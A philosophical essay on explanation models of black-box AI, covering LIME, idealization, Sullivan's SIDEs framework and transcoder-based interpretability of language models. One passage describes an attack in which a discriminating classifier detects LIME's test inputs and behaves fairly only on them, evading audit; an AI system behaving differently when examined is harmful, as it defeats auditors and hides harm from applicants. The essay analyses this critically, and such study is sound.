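Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways. First, they removed neurons and connections to find *circuits*, parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85. They then assigned logical operations to the neurons in each circuit in every way that fitted the neurons' activity, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where either one passed every interchange intervention. Both algorithms passed, in a total of 159 ways. Most of these accounts contradict each other about which steps the network performs or where it performs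 them.

Choosing the simplest account still left more than one. The median number of circuit interpretations rose with network size, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and every network had more than one. XOR is unusually easy to match, though, because it has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so a wrong account has few chances to fail. Training one network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number of accounts, at least up to four operations. Nobody knows how many accounts would fit a large language model, where researchers can't list them all.

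Having several accounts may not be a problem. Méloux and colleagues mention that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If an engineer only wants to know what will happen when she changes part of the network, any account that predicts this correctly is enough. But if she also claims that the network first computes "A or B", she can't justify that claim by showing that her account passed, when another account that denies it also passed.

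These results also affect critics who object that an explanation model uses a different algorithm from the black box, because they need a standard for when two algorithms are the same. Almost any explanation model that gives the right outputs could meet a very permissive standard, and no readable model could meet a very strict one.

### Replacing part of a language model

The question about algorithms has become practical for language models, because some researchers now build a second model specifically to learn about the steps inside the original, which LIME cannot show. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic call this second model a *replacement model*.

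A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, by passing text through layers. In each layer, *attention* moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons then transforms it. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes the blocks hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention and replace the blocks with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a large set of units called *features*. Many features respond to something a person can recognize, such as the word "digital" or a number ending in 6.

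They train the transcoder by minimizing

Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + (sparsity penalty),

where the sum runs over the layers. For each layer ℓ, y_ℓ is the output of the original block of neurons, and ŷ_ℓ is the transcoder's imitation of it. A feature can contribute to the imitation of its own layer and of every later one. The sparsity penalty grows with the number of active features and the strength of their activity.

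LIME's formula has the same two parts, but LIME only has to match the original's final answers, while the transcoder has to match the output of every block. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, has 30 million features. It counts as simple only because about 235 of them are active for an average token, so a person studying one short text can ignore nearly all the others.

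The best replacement model for a smaller research model with 18 layers chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of texts. Ameisen and colleagues made this test hard by including only tokens that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a different model, on 50 prompts for each stage of the process it studied. The gap between the two figures may be due more to the choice of texts than to the quality of the replacements.

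Ameisen and colleagues can reproduce the original model's outputs exactly on a single text by measuring the transcoder's error at each layer, adding it back as a correction, and holding the attention fixed. But this would work with any transcoder, however bad, because a worse one would only need larger corrections. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the features are right, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that the corrected version may still use different mechanisms from the original.

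### How Claude adds 36 and 59

To work out how the original model produced a token, Ameisen and colleagues draw an *attribution graph*, which shows how strongly each active feature in the corrected replacement influenced the other features and the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph had one path for the size of the sum and another for its last digit. Features on the first path estimated that the sum was about 92. On the second, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activated a feature for "ends in 5", and the two paths together gave 95.

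Schoolchildren learn to add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry 1, which also gives 95, so the answer alone can't show which method Claude used. The researchers therefore intervened on the original model. They set the "ends in 6" features to the negative of their normal values and inserted the result into Claude's computation. The last-digit path shut down, the path for the size of the sum continued mostly as before, and Claude confidently answered 98.

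The intervention changed the last digit but not the tens digit, which is good evidence that the two paths exist in Claude itself and are largely separate. The researchers advise readers not to make too much of the exact digits. The answer 98 is what we would expect if Claude had used the 9 twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But when they reversed "ends in 9" instead, Claude answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2.

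In broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues took many pairs of features, switched off the first feature in each pair, and measured how much the second changed. They ranked the pairs by this change and by the first feature's influence on the second according to the graph. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They then made the same changes in the corrected replacement and in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

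Larger transcoders matched the original model's next token more often, but the effects of interventions in them matched those in the original slightly less well in direction and considerably less well in size. A team that chose its replacement model by fidelity alone could therefore choose one that reflects the original's steps less accurately.

The interventions in the case studies were also fairly lenient tests. The researchers usually changed several related features at once, checked whether the effects went in the expected direction, and reported the range of layers where the effect was greatest. Such tests can confirm a rough account like the one about addition, but they mostly don't check the graphs' far more detailed claims about how much each feature influences the others.

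Some graphs leave out the most interesting step. In one example, Claude had to choose the year the Second World War ended and correctly answered "B", for 1945. The graph accurately attributed this answer to features that respond to text after the letter B, but it was nearly useless as an explanation because it did not show how Claude had recognized 1945 as the correct year. That step depended on attention, which the method holds fixed.

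### Matching outputs by a different route

Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind *Circuit Tracing*, used a tiny network to show how a transcoder can go wrong about mechanisms. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, starts with a network that turns each number in a list into its absolute value, so that −0.4 becomes 0.4. For each number x, it calculates

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

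where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these two features for each number, so it worked as the original did.

Olah then repeated one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data until it made up about 5% of the total. The transcoder developed a new feature that responded specifically to this list and reproduced it. The original has no such feature and treats the list like any other. The transcoder developed one because its training favors using few features, and one special feature can replace three ordinary ones. Both give the correct output, so comparing outputs for this list wouldn't reveal the difference.

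A small change to the list would reveal the memorized feature. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, only the first output changes in the original model, but in the transcoder the memorized feature responds more strongly and raises all three outputs. Olah suggests training transcoders to match how quickly the original's outputs change with its inputs, as well as the outputs themselves. In his example, this removed the memorized feature but left the ordinary ones slightly distorted. He presents the note as preliminary.

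A transcoder can also skip steps that the original performs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a network whose builders set every weight by hand, so they know its algorithm. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) in two steps:

1. Four neurons compare the inputs: e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1). If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same goes for c, d, g and h.
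2. One neuron calculates i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). It is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

According to an online write-up of the same research, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced all these values perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, but it had no active features in the second layer. It had become a lookup table of eight features in the first layer. Four of them responded to the four inputs for which the answer is "true" and directly set both the intermediate results and the final answer. In the real network, the final neuron computes its output from e, f, g and h, and cutting that connection breaks the network. A researcher who trusted the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network goes from inputs to answer in one step.

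The training objective encourages this shortcut. A transcoder's sparsity penalty grows with each active feature, but it grows little or not at all when a feature that is already active also writes to later layers. Doing everything early therefore results in a lower penalty than copying the original's steps. A transcoder that covers only one layer at a time can't take this shortcut, and in the same experiment it did use features in the second layer.

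Real language models show signs of the same problem. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2, nearly all the influence on the answer came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, but was spread fairly evenly over all the layers with single-layer transcoders. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true steps in either model.

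These findings make one conclusion in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* hard to accept. The smallest model in that work seemed to lack circuits for extracting information, and the paper takes the 98.7% agreement as evidence that a poor replacement wasn't the reason. The circuits may really be absent, but a high rate of agreement can't rule out a poor replacement, because the transcoder for the XOR network agreed with its original 100% of the time and still lacked a step.

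Researchers can also try to build the explanation from the original's own parts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) keeps only some of a language model's neurons and trains a simple linear correction for their combined output. In several language models, the resulting replacements matched the original's next-token predictions more closely than transcoders did, but were considerably worse at reproducing the output of each block of neurons. A replacement can therefore give answers closer to the original's even though its internal states differ more.

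An explanation built from the original model's own parts can also get the mechanism wrong. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* examines language models trained so that only a small fraction of their weights are nonzero, to make them easier to interpret. Researchers can prune such a model down to a small circuit that still performs a narrow task well. The post presents evidence that these circuits may not perform the task the way the full model does. Similarly, one of Méloux's 85 circuits could compute XOR without being the part that the network relies on.

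### Which inferences depend on the algorithm?

Steve only wants to know whether a higher income would help. A model that uses a different algorithm can be exactly right about that, just as the formula is exactly right about the effect of raising n. So Fleisher is right that inferences about outputs or dependence don't require a similar algorithm.

If the bank's forms don't ask for race, an auditor might need to know whether the software infers it from other entries and then uses it. An explanation model that makes the same decisions as the software can't settle this, because software that never represents race could make those decisions from postcodes. She would have to find a part of the software that tracks race, change it while leaving the application the same, and see whether the decision changes. An explanation model could show her where to look only if it matched the software's internal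 steps.

An explanation model wouldn't have to match all of the original system's steps. The account of how Claude adds needs to be right about the separate paths for size and last digit, but it can be wrong about how Claude recognizes a 6. In general, an inference about process requires the model and the system to be similar only in the steps the inference is about, and only at that level of detail. Repairing or altering a system from the inside also requires similarity in the relevant steps. An engineer who studied only the formula wouldn't know where to look for the fault in a loop that skips 37.

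Inputs that nobody has tested are a harder case. In a comment on the online write-up on transcoders, one reader said that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers replied that two circuits could multiply any two numbers correctly and still work differently, so a circuit could predict every output and be a wrong description of the process. Both are right, but about different inferences. Someone who only wants predictions doesn't strictly need a similar algorithm, since a different one may give the same answers everywhere.

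It is hard to know whether an explanation model will match the original system on inputs that haven't been tested. The loop and the formula would agree in any number of tests with positive numbers, but they give different answers at −3. A record of matching answers supports predictions about similar inputs, but gives much weaker support for predictions about dissimilar ones. Researchers would have a reason to expect agreement on those too if they had shown that the two systems work in the same way.

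## Is the comparison with idealized scientific models sound?

The models-of-models view depends on an analogy. The ideal gas law works differently from a gas and sometimes gives wrong answers, but people learn from it. Fleisher infers that they can learn from LIME's equations too. If the gas law helps because of something that LIME's equations lack, its success is not evidence that they help too.

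Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter noticed the similarity in 2019 and counted it against explanation models. They objected that scientific models are very different from the explanations that philosophers and psychologists usually study, including everyday ones, so researchers shouldn't concentrate on building more explanation models. Páez replied in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) that the similarity counts in their favour, because scientific models offer an indirect way to understand something and a suitably adapted model could do the same for a black box. Steve might well prefer the sort of answer a loan officer would give him, but that doesn't show that a model can't justify a conclusion about the software.

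### Knowing what the model leaves out

Aleks Knoks and Thomas Raleigh, philosophers at the University of Luxembourg, surveyed this debate in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation* (2022). They agree with Fleisher on the main point and see no reason in principle why a simplified model of a network can't give some genuine understanding. But they think it is much harder to tell a good simplification from a bad one for networks than for most things scientists study. They returned to the subject in *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models* (2025).

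An economist who builds a simple model of a recession chooses what to leave out, so she has some idea of how much the omissions matter. According to Knoks and Raleigh, we lack this "independent grip" on a neural network because we don't know how it turns inputs into outputs. So we can't say in what respects an explanation model simplifies the network, or when the features it leaves out might become important.

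Fleisher could reply that scientists have often used a model well without such understanding. Robert Boyle published the part of the gas law that relates pressure to volume in 1662, long before anyone had a good theory of molecules. Experimenters found where the law fails by compressing gases and measuring the pressure, and van der Waals proposed an explanation for the failures in 1873. Engineers can find the limits of an explanation model in the same way, by comparing it with the original on increasingly distant inputs.

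The worry also exaggerates how little we know about LIME's simplifications. The user decides in advance that the explanation will be a short sum with one term per input, so she knows that it leaves out curves and interactions between inputs. She doesn't know how large these are, but she can often measure them. In the multiplication example, the linear fit near (2, 3) missed the term (x1 − 2)(x2 − 3). If an engineer allows a term for the two changes multiplied together and fits the equation again, she gets

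g = 6 + 3(x1 − 2) + 2(x2 − 3) + 1 · (x1 − 2)(x2 − 3),

which agrees with the original everywhere. The new coefficient, 1, is a measure of what the shorter equation left out. The coefficient B in the virial equation plays the same role for a gas.

But physicists know from theory that the later terms of the virial equation shrink as the gas gets thinner, so they can stop after one or two terms and be confident that they have lost little. No comparable theory covers neural networks in general. If an engineer feeds random answers to the software described earlier, which asks 20 yes-or-no questions and refuses anyone with an odd number of "yes" answers, she will find that no single question has any effect on average. If she adds terms for pairs and triples of questions, she will find that none of the 190 pairs or 1,140 triples has an effect either. Her equation won't improve until she includes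 a term for all 20 questions at once.

She could at least tell from the poor fit that something was wrong, but the fit wouldn't reveal that she had missed a rule that leads to only a handful of refusals. An economist might also miss such a factor, so the difference is one of degree, but this is still the most serious published doubt about the comparison.

 

### Distortions that nobody chose

A physicist who sets molecular interactions to zero does so deliberately, but LIME's distortions are only partly deliberate. Ribeiro and colleagues chose linear equations, and the user chooses how many words the explanation may contain. A statistical procedure then selects the words, so nobody has judged that the omitted ones are unimportant.

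Scientists also use data to set some details of their models. For example, the constants a and b in the van der Waals equation come from measurements of each gas. But van der Waals decided what the constants stand for and had a physical reason to include them. LIME's procedure selects both the factors and their sizes based only on fit. LIME's linear form is therefore an idealization in the ordinary sense, while a zero weight for a particular word is closer to an unchecked result.

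The zeros create another problem for readers without technical training. Flagging works only if the reader recognizes the zero as false, as a physics student does because she already knows that molecules interact. Steve doesn't know how the bank's software works. If the bank shows him a chart with six bars and leaves out the other inputs, nothing on it will look false to him, and he may conclude that the software never used them.

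So simplification helps Steve more than it helps an expert, but flagging works best for people who already know a lot about the system. *Idealization and Explainable AI* says the choice of idealization should depend on the audience, and recommends methods like LIME for non-technical people because these methods give simple, readable explanations. This is reasonable if the bank also tells Steve in words what a missing bar means. For example, it could write that small changes to his other entries would have made little difference, but large changes might have mattered.

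Knoks and Raleigh summarize a broader objection from Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, which concerns laypeople. A patient who sees an attractive heatmap may believe that it represents how the network reached its diagnosis, but for all she knows, the method that produced the heatmap is as opaque as the network. This is true, but most people who rely on the gas law have never tested it either, and they reasonably trust it because generations of physicists have. The patient likewise needs someone competent to have tested the heatmap, preferably someone with no financial interest in whether she trusts it.

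### Neither temporary nor minimal

Páez also calls explanation models "models of models", but denies that they fit either of the two standard kinds of idealization. He discusses simple global models, while Fleisher's main example is LIME.

A *Galilean idealization* is a distortion that scientists introduce because the full problem is too hard to calculate, and that they hope to remove when they have better mathematics or faster computers. For example, an engineer might ignore air resistance in a first calculation and add it later. Páez points out that removing the distortions from a rule list doesn't depend on faster computers, since the accurate model already exists and runs on the bank's machines. If engineers removed every distortion from the list, "it would become the very object it is meant to explain".

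He is right, but many idealizations in science are permanent too. Physicists have had the van der Waals equation for 150 years and still use the ideal gas law. Biologists don't plan to replace the assumption of an infinite bat population with a complete census. In a footnote, Fleisher describes Galilean idealizations only as distortions used purely for simplification, without requiring that anyone intend to remove them. LIME's linear equations might count as Galilean idealizations under that looser definition. Fleisher sets the classification aside because his argument doesn't depend on it.

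An *Aristotelian* or *minimalist idealization* keeps only the factors that made a difference. Strevens's account of the gas law is an example. Páez argues that simple explanation models can't be minimalist because of the *Rashomon effect*, in which many different models are about equally accurate. These models may use different inputs and weight them differently. He thinks there should be only one correct minimal model, because in a given context a factor either makes a difference or it doesn't.

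Suppose a bank's software approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: a good income, a steady job and no missed payments. Suppose also that all eight combinations of met and unmet conditions are equally common. A rule that approves everyone with a good income agrees with the software on six of the eight, so it has 75% fidelity. A rule that uses only jobs or only missed payments has the same fidelity, even though each of the three rules uses a different input.

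As Páez would expect, none of these rules is the correct minimal model, because each leaves out the other two conditions. But each names a condition that makes a difference to some applicants. The earlier postcode rule was worse, since it perfectly matched the decisions of software that refused people because of their race, yet named an input that the software ignored. The Rashomon effect includes both situations, and an engineer can tell them apart by changing one input at a time. A better income changes the answer for anyone who meets exactly one of the other two conditions, whereas a new postcode never changes the answer of the software that used race.

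Páez attributes the effect to the lack of a known ground truth. For inferences about dependence, however, the black box itself provides one, because researchers can test whether its answer changes without knowing how the software works. His evidence also comes from models that were not built to imitate a black box. Letham and colleagues, whom he quotes on how many good rule lists there usually are, trained their lists to predict strokes from patients' records. Another of his examples, a two-item checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial, was learned from court records. Researchers who imitate a black box probably also find many good models, but they can rule some out by running the black box on invented cases, whereas nobody can find out whether a particular patient would have avoided a stroke if she had been ten years younger.

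Michael Weisberg, whose classification Páez draws on, described a third kind of idealization in 2007, beyond the standard ones, in which scientists deliberately keep several incompatible models of the same thing because each is useful for something different. The three rules about loans fit this description quite well. Fleisher (2023) presents his view as a response to the problem that explanation methods disagree. It is a good response when each method has captured part of the truth, but it doesn't help with the postcode rule.

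Páez's objection counts against one part of Fleisher's argument. An income rule that omits jobs can't flag them as irrelevant, because jobs are relevant. At most, the rule focuses on one pattern among several, as the bat model does, and readers need to know that.

### Representation for a user

If an explanation model isn't a standard idealization, something else has to connect it to the black box. Durán thinks there must be a formal connection, such as an *isomorphism* (a perfect match between the structures of the two models) or some weaker similarity, and complains that nobody specifies it. Knoks and Raleigh agree that the connection needs explaining, but add that similarities are too easy to find without further restrictions. The untrained networks illustrate this, since they passed tests for algorithms they couldn't carry out.

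Páez gives up the search for a purely structural connection. On his *pragmatic* account, representation relates a model, its target and a user. A decision tree represents the black box because its developer intends someone to use it that way.

A developer's intention can determine what the tree is a model of, but not whether anyone can learn from it. For example, a developer could intend a list of random rules to represent the bank's software. Páez recognizes this and holds that an explanation model's value lies in its successful use. On this view, a person understands a system if she can use it, change its results and correctly infer what would happen if things were different. Researchers can therefore test understanding by watching what people do, without guessing what they are thinking.

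One of Páez's examples is a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees, which classified patients as having a high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. Bastani and colleagues extracted a single small tree from it. A patient can see from the tree that lowering her cholesterol and using less tobacco would together make a large difference to her classification. In a study, people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with this tree than with a rule list. Páez requires that such a model approximate the original's performance reasonably well, and that researchers test whether people can understand it.

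His account is attractive, but "successful use" has to be defined carefully. A bank employee could use the postcode rule to correctly predict every decision about real applicants. If she then advised a rejected applicant to move house, her advice would fail. Páez can answer that she didn't understand the software, because she made a false inference about what would happen if the postcode changed. But then the explanation model has to be right about how the software's outputs depend on its inputs. That is a relation between the model and its target, and whether it holds doesn't depend on what the developer intended.

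The user still matters, because her purpose determines which dependences the model has to get right. Fleisher similarly holds that the right idealization depends on the audience. The two philosophers therefore differ little in practice, although Páez insists more strongly on studies with users. Such studies have to compare people's answers with the black box's outputs, which the study of MUSE's rules didn't do.

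In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan argues that the machine-learning models scientists use to study the world are themselves highly idealized toy models, and that they can succeed even though they aren't similar to their targets. If she is right, an explanation model of such a system simplifies something that is already a simplification. This doesn't affect Steve, who is asking about the software, but it does affect a biologist who hopes to learn about cells from an explanation of a network that predicts how cells behave, because both models may distort the part she cares about.

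### Do local explanations need a global one first?

Páez thinks that methods like LIME can't provide understanding by themselves. Someone who wants to know why a network labelled a photograph "dog" can hide the ears, dim the light or flip the picture, and see what happens. In his view, this gives her separate correlations that she can't generalize in any obvious way. To reason properly about what would have happened if the input had been different, she first needs a general idea of how the system relates inputs to outputs, which a simple global model can supply. With a decision tree, for example, she can follow a different branch and read off the result.

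In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) make the related complaint that explaining a system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole. They argue that society needs this broader understanding for purposes such as safety. But they recommend studying the mechanisms inside the system, whereas Páez is content with a simple model of its inputs and outputs.

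Steve can't tell from LIME's equation how far it applies, but he doesn't need a global model to find out, because someone could run the software on a few applications with much higher incomes.

The students who saw LIME's explanations of wolves and huskies also had no global model, but nearly all of them named snow. Páez allows in a footnote that developers can build a general hypothesis from local results, although he considers a global explanation more systematic. The students' success suggests that other people can build one too, at least when the pattern is this simple.

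A global model can even mislead someone about her own case. Suppose an applicant meets none of a bank's three conditions. The rule that considers only income predicts that a higher income would get her approved, but the software would still refuse her because she would meet only one condition. Editing her application one entry at a time would show that no single improvement is enough. Global models help us know what to expect from a system in general, but the evidence doesn't show that they have to come first.

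Páez's argument about advice is stronger. He cites Karimi and colleagues, who studied methods that find the smallest change to an application that would reverse a decision. Acting on these suggestions may not work, because the methods ignore causal relationships in the world. A better-paid job, for instance, would change more than Steve's income. Páez acknowledges that a simple global model doesn't contain this causal information either.

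### Can falsehoods themselves help?

Potochnik thinks that what people learn from the gas law is partly due to the false assumption behind it, while Sullivan and Khalifa treat that assumption as a mere convenience. Elgin agrees with Potochnik. She calls idealizations "felicitous falsehoods" and requires only that a model be "true enough" for its context. *Quasi-factivists*, who include Khalifa and Jonathan Kvanvig, think that understanding requires a mostly truthful representation, and Kvanvig says that idealized models offer understanding only "in an honorific sense".

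A student can learn something true from the gas law about heating a sealed can, and she can know it without believing that molecules never interact. So Kvanvig's view does not seem to threaten Fleisher's position, which requires idealized models to give real understanding.

The same goes for explanation models. Instead of telling Steve that its software is a linear equation, the bank could tell him that, for applications close to his, an extra 1,000 of income raises the software's score by about 2 points, and that this estimate was within half a point in nine out of ten tests. If the tests came out that way, the statement contains no falsehood, and a quasi-factivist can accept it as it stands. Elgin and Potochnik can add that Steve would never have noticed the pattern in a full description of the network. Both sides would ask for the same tests, so Fleisher's argument doesn't depend on which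 side is right.

Fleisher's definition requires information about causal patterns. The employee with the postcode rule therefore doesn't count as understanding the software, because the postcode isn't a cause of its decisions. If someone took "true enough" to mean "good enough to predict what usually happens", she would count as understanding it, and the dispute would matter more.

Páez (2019) drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the demand for truth. As Knoks and Raleigh report, he argued that a genuine explanation has to be true and that models of a black box are always false, so nobody can explain a black box's decisions in the traditional sense. On his view, people can at best gain a looser understanding of the system as a whole, as engineers understand a collapsed bridge using Newton's physics.

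This argument conflates a model with the claims people draw from it. Newton's physics is strictly speaking false, but it can still be true that a bridge fell because the load was too heavy for its cables. Similarly, snow did make the classifier more likely to output "wolf", even though LIME's linear equation misdescribed how the classifier worked. Oh defends a middle position, "bounded factivity", which accepts approximate explanations without entirely dropping the requirement of truth.

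### Experimenting on black boxes

Fleisher says that people who study black boxes are in roughly the same position as other scientists. They can experiment much more easily, though, because experiments that took years with bats take minutes with a black box. Most classifiers also give the same answer whenever they get the same input, whereas a bat may behave differently because it remembers the earlier experiment. Developers can copy a network, switch off parts of it or retrain it without one of its inputs, but biologists can't rerun the evolution of bats without reciprocity.

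This advantage helps to answer another of Durán's objections, which Knoks and Raleigh also describe. Durán thinks that typical post hoc explanations are no better than Ptolemy's explanation of why planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. In Ptolemy's model, each planet travels around a small circle while that circle moves around the Earth. The model predicted the planets' positions fairly well, but the explanation was wrong. Planets appear to move backwards because we watch them from an Earth that is itself in orbit.

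Ptolemy could only watch the sky; he couldn't move the Earth to see whether the planets' loops changed. Explanation models fitted to past records, such as ProPublica's model of COMPAS, have the same weakness. LIME's equations don't, because LIME varies the inputs and observes how the system's outputs change. Durán's comparison still applies to inferences about the process that produces those outputs.

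The ease of experimenting also weakens Fleisher's point that scientists have to rely on imperfect models. A bank that wants to know whether a higher income would have changed Steve's result can type in the higher income. An explanation model is useful because there are too many such questions to ask one by one (an application with 60 entries has 1,770 pairs of entries that might interact), and it can help the bank choose which to test. Astronomers often have to rely on models that they can't test directly, but a bank usually doesn't have that excuse for leaving its explanations untested.

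Unless the bank gives Steve access to run these tests or a regulator runs them, he has only past decisions to go on, just as Ptolemy had only the past positions of the planets.

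## What evidence can justify an inference from an explanation model?

If the bank tells Steve that LIME's equation is an idealization, he still needs a reason to think it is a good one, because scientists have built plenty of bad idealized models. Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone doesn't discredit an explanation, but she objects that he shows only what methods like LIME aim to do, not that they succeed. Her framework, SIDEs (separating idealizations from deceptive explanations), is a way to check whether they do.

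### A simplification that blamed farms

Sullivan's example of a bad idealization comes from the Netherlands, where officials use a program called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a planned road or farm would deposit on protected nature areas. To save computation, the program left out traffic nitrogen that landed more than 5 kilometres from the road, but it had no such limit for farms.

Suppose a road and a farm each emit 100 units of nitrogen, of which 40 land within 5 kilometres, 30 between 5 and 25 kilometres away, and 30 further off. The program would count 40 units for the road and 100 for the farm, so the farm would seem to pollute two and a half times as much.

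In January 2021 the Raad van State, the Netherlands' highest administrative court, considered a plan to extend a motorway near Arnhem. The court explained in *Minister I&W moet stikstofgevolgen tracébesluit ViA15 beter motiveren* (2021) that the minister had given no good reason for treating traffic differently from farms. An official committee had already asked for equal treatment. According to Pig Business's *Commissie-Hordijk*, the committee thought that if either deserved a limit, it was farms, because more of their ammonia lands close by.

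The government then chose a single limit of 25 kilometres for every kind of source, as Groningen Seaports' *Q&A besluit afstandsgrens 25 km* explains. This is still a large simplification. According to a minister's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, about half of the nitrogen deposited in the Netherlands lands more than 25 kilometres from its source. But the court accepted the new limit in April 2023. A later letter to the Tweede Kamer explains that this time the minister had supported the limit with research reports and an expert opinion.

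In the example, the road and the farm would now count for 70 units each. The new rule is less accurate about the farm than the old one, but it gets the comparison with the road right, and people need that comparison to assign blame.

An explanation model can attribute an effect to the wrong feature in the same way. Suppose LIME sorts incomes into ten narrow ranges and debts into two broad ones. The broad ranges may hide much of the effect of debts, and income may then look more important than it is. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines such choices in a controlled comparison of SHAP and LIME.

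### Sullivan's four phases

In SIDEs, researchers examine an explanation in four phases, beginning with its purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME to help people decide whether to trust a classifier, but Sullivan points out that trust has different sources. A patient may trust a diagnosis she doesn't understand because she trusts her doctor. An engineer may withhold trust until she understands the reasons, so a chart that reassures the patient could be useless to the engineer.

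The *idealization practice* covers how researchers simplify and why they think their simplifications are justified. For example, a physicist can explain why ignoring molecular interactions is harmless in a thin gas. Sullivan finds that computer scientists have said very little of this kind about their own methods. She therefore follows Strevens and adopts the working hypothesis that explanation methods are meant to isolate the difference-makers and distort only what makes no difference.

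The *ideals and rules* phase makes this testable. An ideal is a value, such as isolating difference-makers, and a rule is a test of whether an explanation meets that ideal.

Finally, researchers check the *user-facing explanation*, the chart or letter that Steve receives. The map of the London Underground is another of Sullivan's examples of an idealization, and most passengers probably realize that the tunnels are less straight than the map shows. But Steve may not know what LIME's chart leaves out. The bank could check applicants' understanding by asking them what they think the chart is for and what its limits are. Sullivan also warns of "explanation hacking", in which someone exploits a method's flexibility to show users only the explanations they will find agreeable.

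An idealization succeeds only if it passes every phase and the phases fit together. For example, a bank that wants to explain its decisions fails if it tests only whether applicants like the charts.

### Three candidate rules

Sullivan proposes three rules for when the ideal is to isolate difference-makers. Let b be the black box and e the explanation model.

- *Map*: ∀x b(x) = e(x). For every input x, the two models give the same output. This is perfect fidelity.
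- *Elimination*: ∀Y ⊂ I_e, b(X − Y) = b(X). Here X is the full set of inputs, I_e contains the inputs that e treats as irrelevant, and Y is any selection from I_e. Removing Y must leave the black box's decision unchanged.
- *Prob*: ∀x P(rule(x)) > t. Whichever rule the researcher has chosen must hold with a probability above some threshold t.

Map does not test which inputs an explanation names, so the postcode rule passes it on the bank's own records. Elimination, by contrast, compares two of the black box's decisions and uses the explanation model only for its list of irrelevant inputs, so an equation that got most outputs wrong could still pass.

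The words "any selection" matter because the effects of omitted inputs can cancel out. Suppose LIME omits two inputs, one of which raises an applicant's score by 10 points while the other lowers it by 10. A tester who only removed both together would see no change and conclude that neither matters, even though removing just one could reverse the decision. But 20 omitted inputs allow more than a million selections, so in practice an engineer would have to test a sample.

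Prob makes the other rules less demanding, but Sullivan doubts that even 0.8 is high enough for a claim about causes. She also points out that someone who asks why they were refused wants the actual reason, not the most probable one. For an engineer looking for faults across thousands of decisions, a probable reason may be enough.

### Do current methods pass?

Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods run a considerable risk of idealization failure. LIME and SHAP fail the map condition because their fidelity isn't perfect. She knows of no experiment that tests elimination, although the sufficiency score, which is computed by keeping only the inputs the explanation names, comes close. Instead she relies on evidence that the methods are fragile, especially the attack by Slack and colleagues.

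That attack works because LIME's random variants often look unlike real applications. A dishonest bank can build software that discriminates against real people but recognizes the variants and treats them fairly, much as some diesel cars ran cleanly only when they detected an emissions test. LIME then accurately describes how the software behaves on the variants. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) concludes that audits of this kind can never certify a system as fair, and recommends inspecting the weights directly or using interpretable models. An auditor can make the deception harder by changing one entry at a time in real applications, since the altered applications are more difficult to tell from ordinary ones.

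*Counterfactual explanations* report a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned 5,000 more". Their defenders say such an explanation cannot be false, because the black box itself produced the new answer. Sullivan replies that many changes would reverse a decision and the method has to pick some of them, which implies those are the ones that matter. If the bank reports only changes that applicants can make, it will never mention race, even if race made the biggest difference.

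The evidence supports "risk" better than "failure". Map is an unreasonable standard for LIME because LIME doesn't try to match the original system everywhere. An attack using a deliberately deceptive classifier shows that LIME can miss the most important input, but not how often it does so when nobody is trying to fool it. The verdict also depends on Sullivan's working hypothesis. She allows that explanation methods might use another kind of idealization, but warns against inventing a new kind just to declare them successful.

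### High income or high savings

Elimination would still have a weakness if engineers could test every selection. Suppose a bank's software approves anyone who earns more than 40,000 or has saved more than 10,000. It approves an applicant who earns 50,000 and has saved 20,000.

One explanation is that only her income mattered. To test it, an engineer sets her savings to zero. The software still approves her because of her income, so the explanation passes. Another explanation is that only her savings mattered. The engineer restores her savings and sets her income to zero. The software approves her again, so this explanation also passes, although it contradicts the first.

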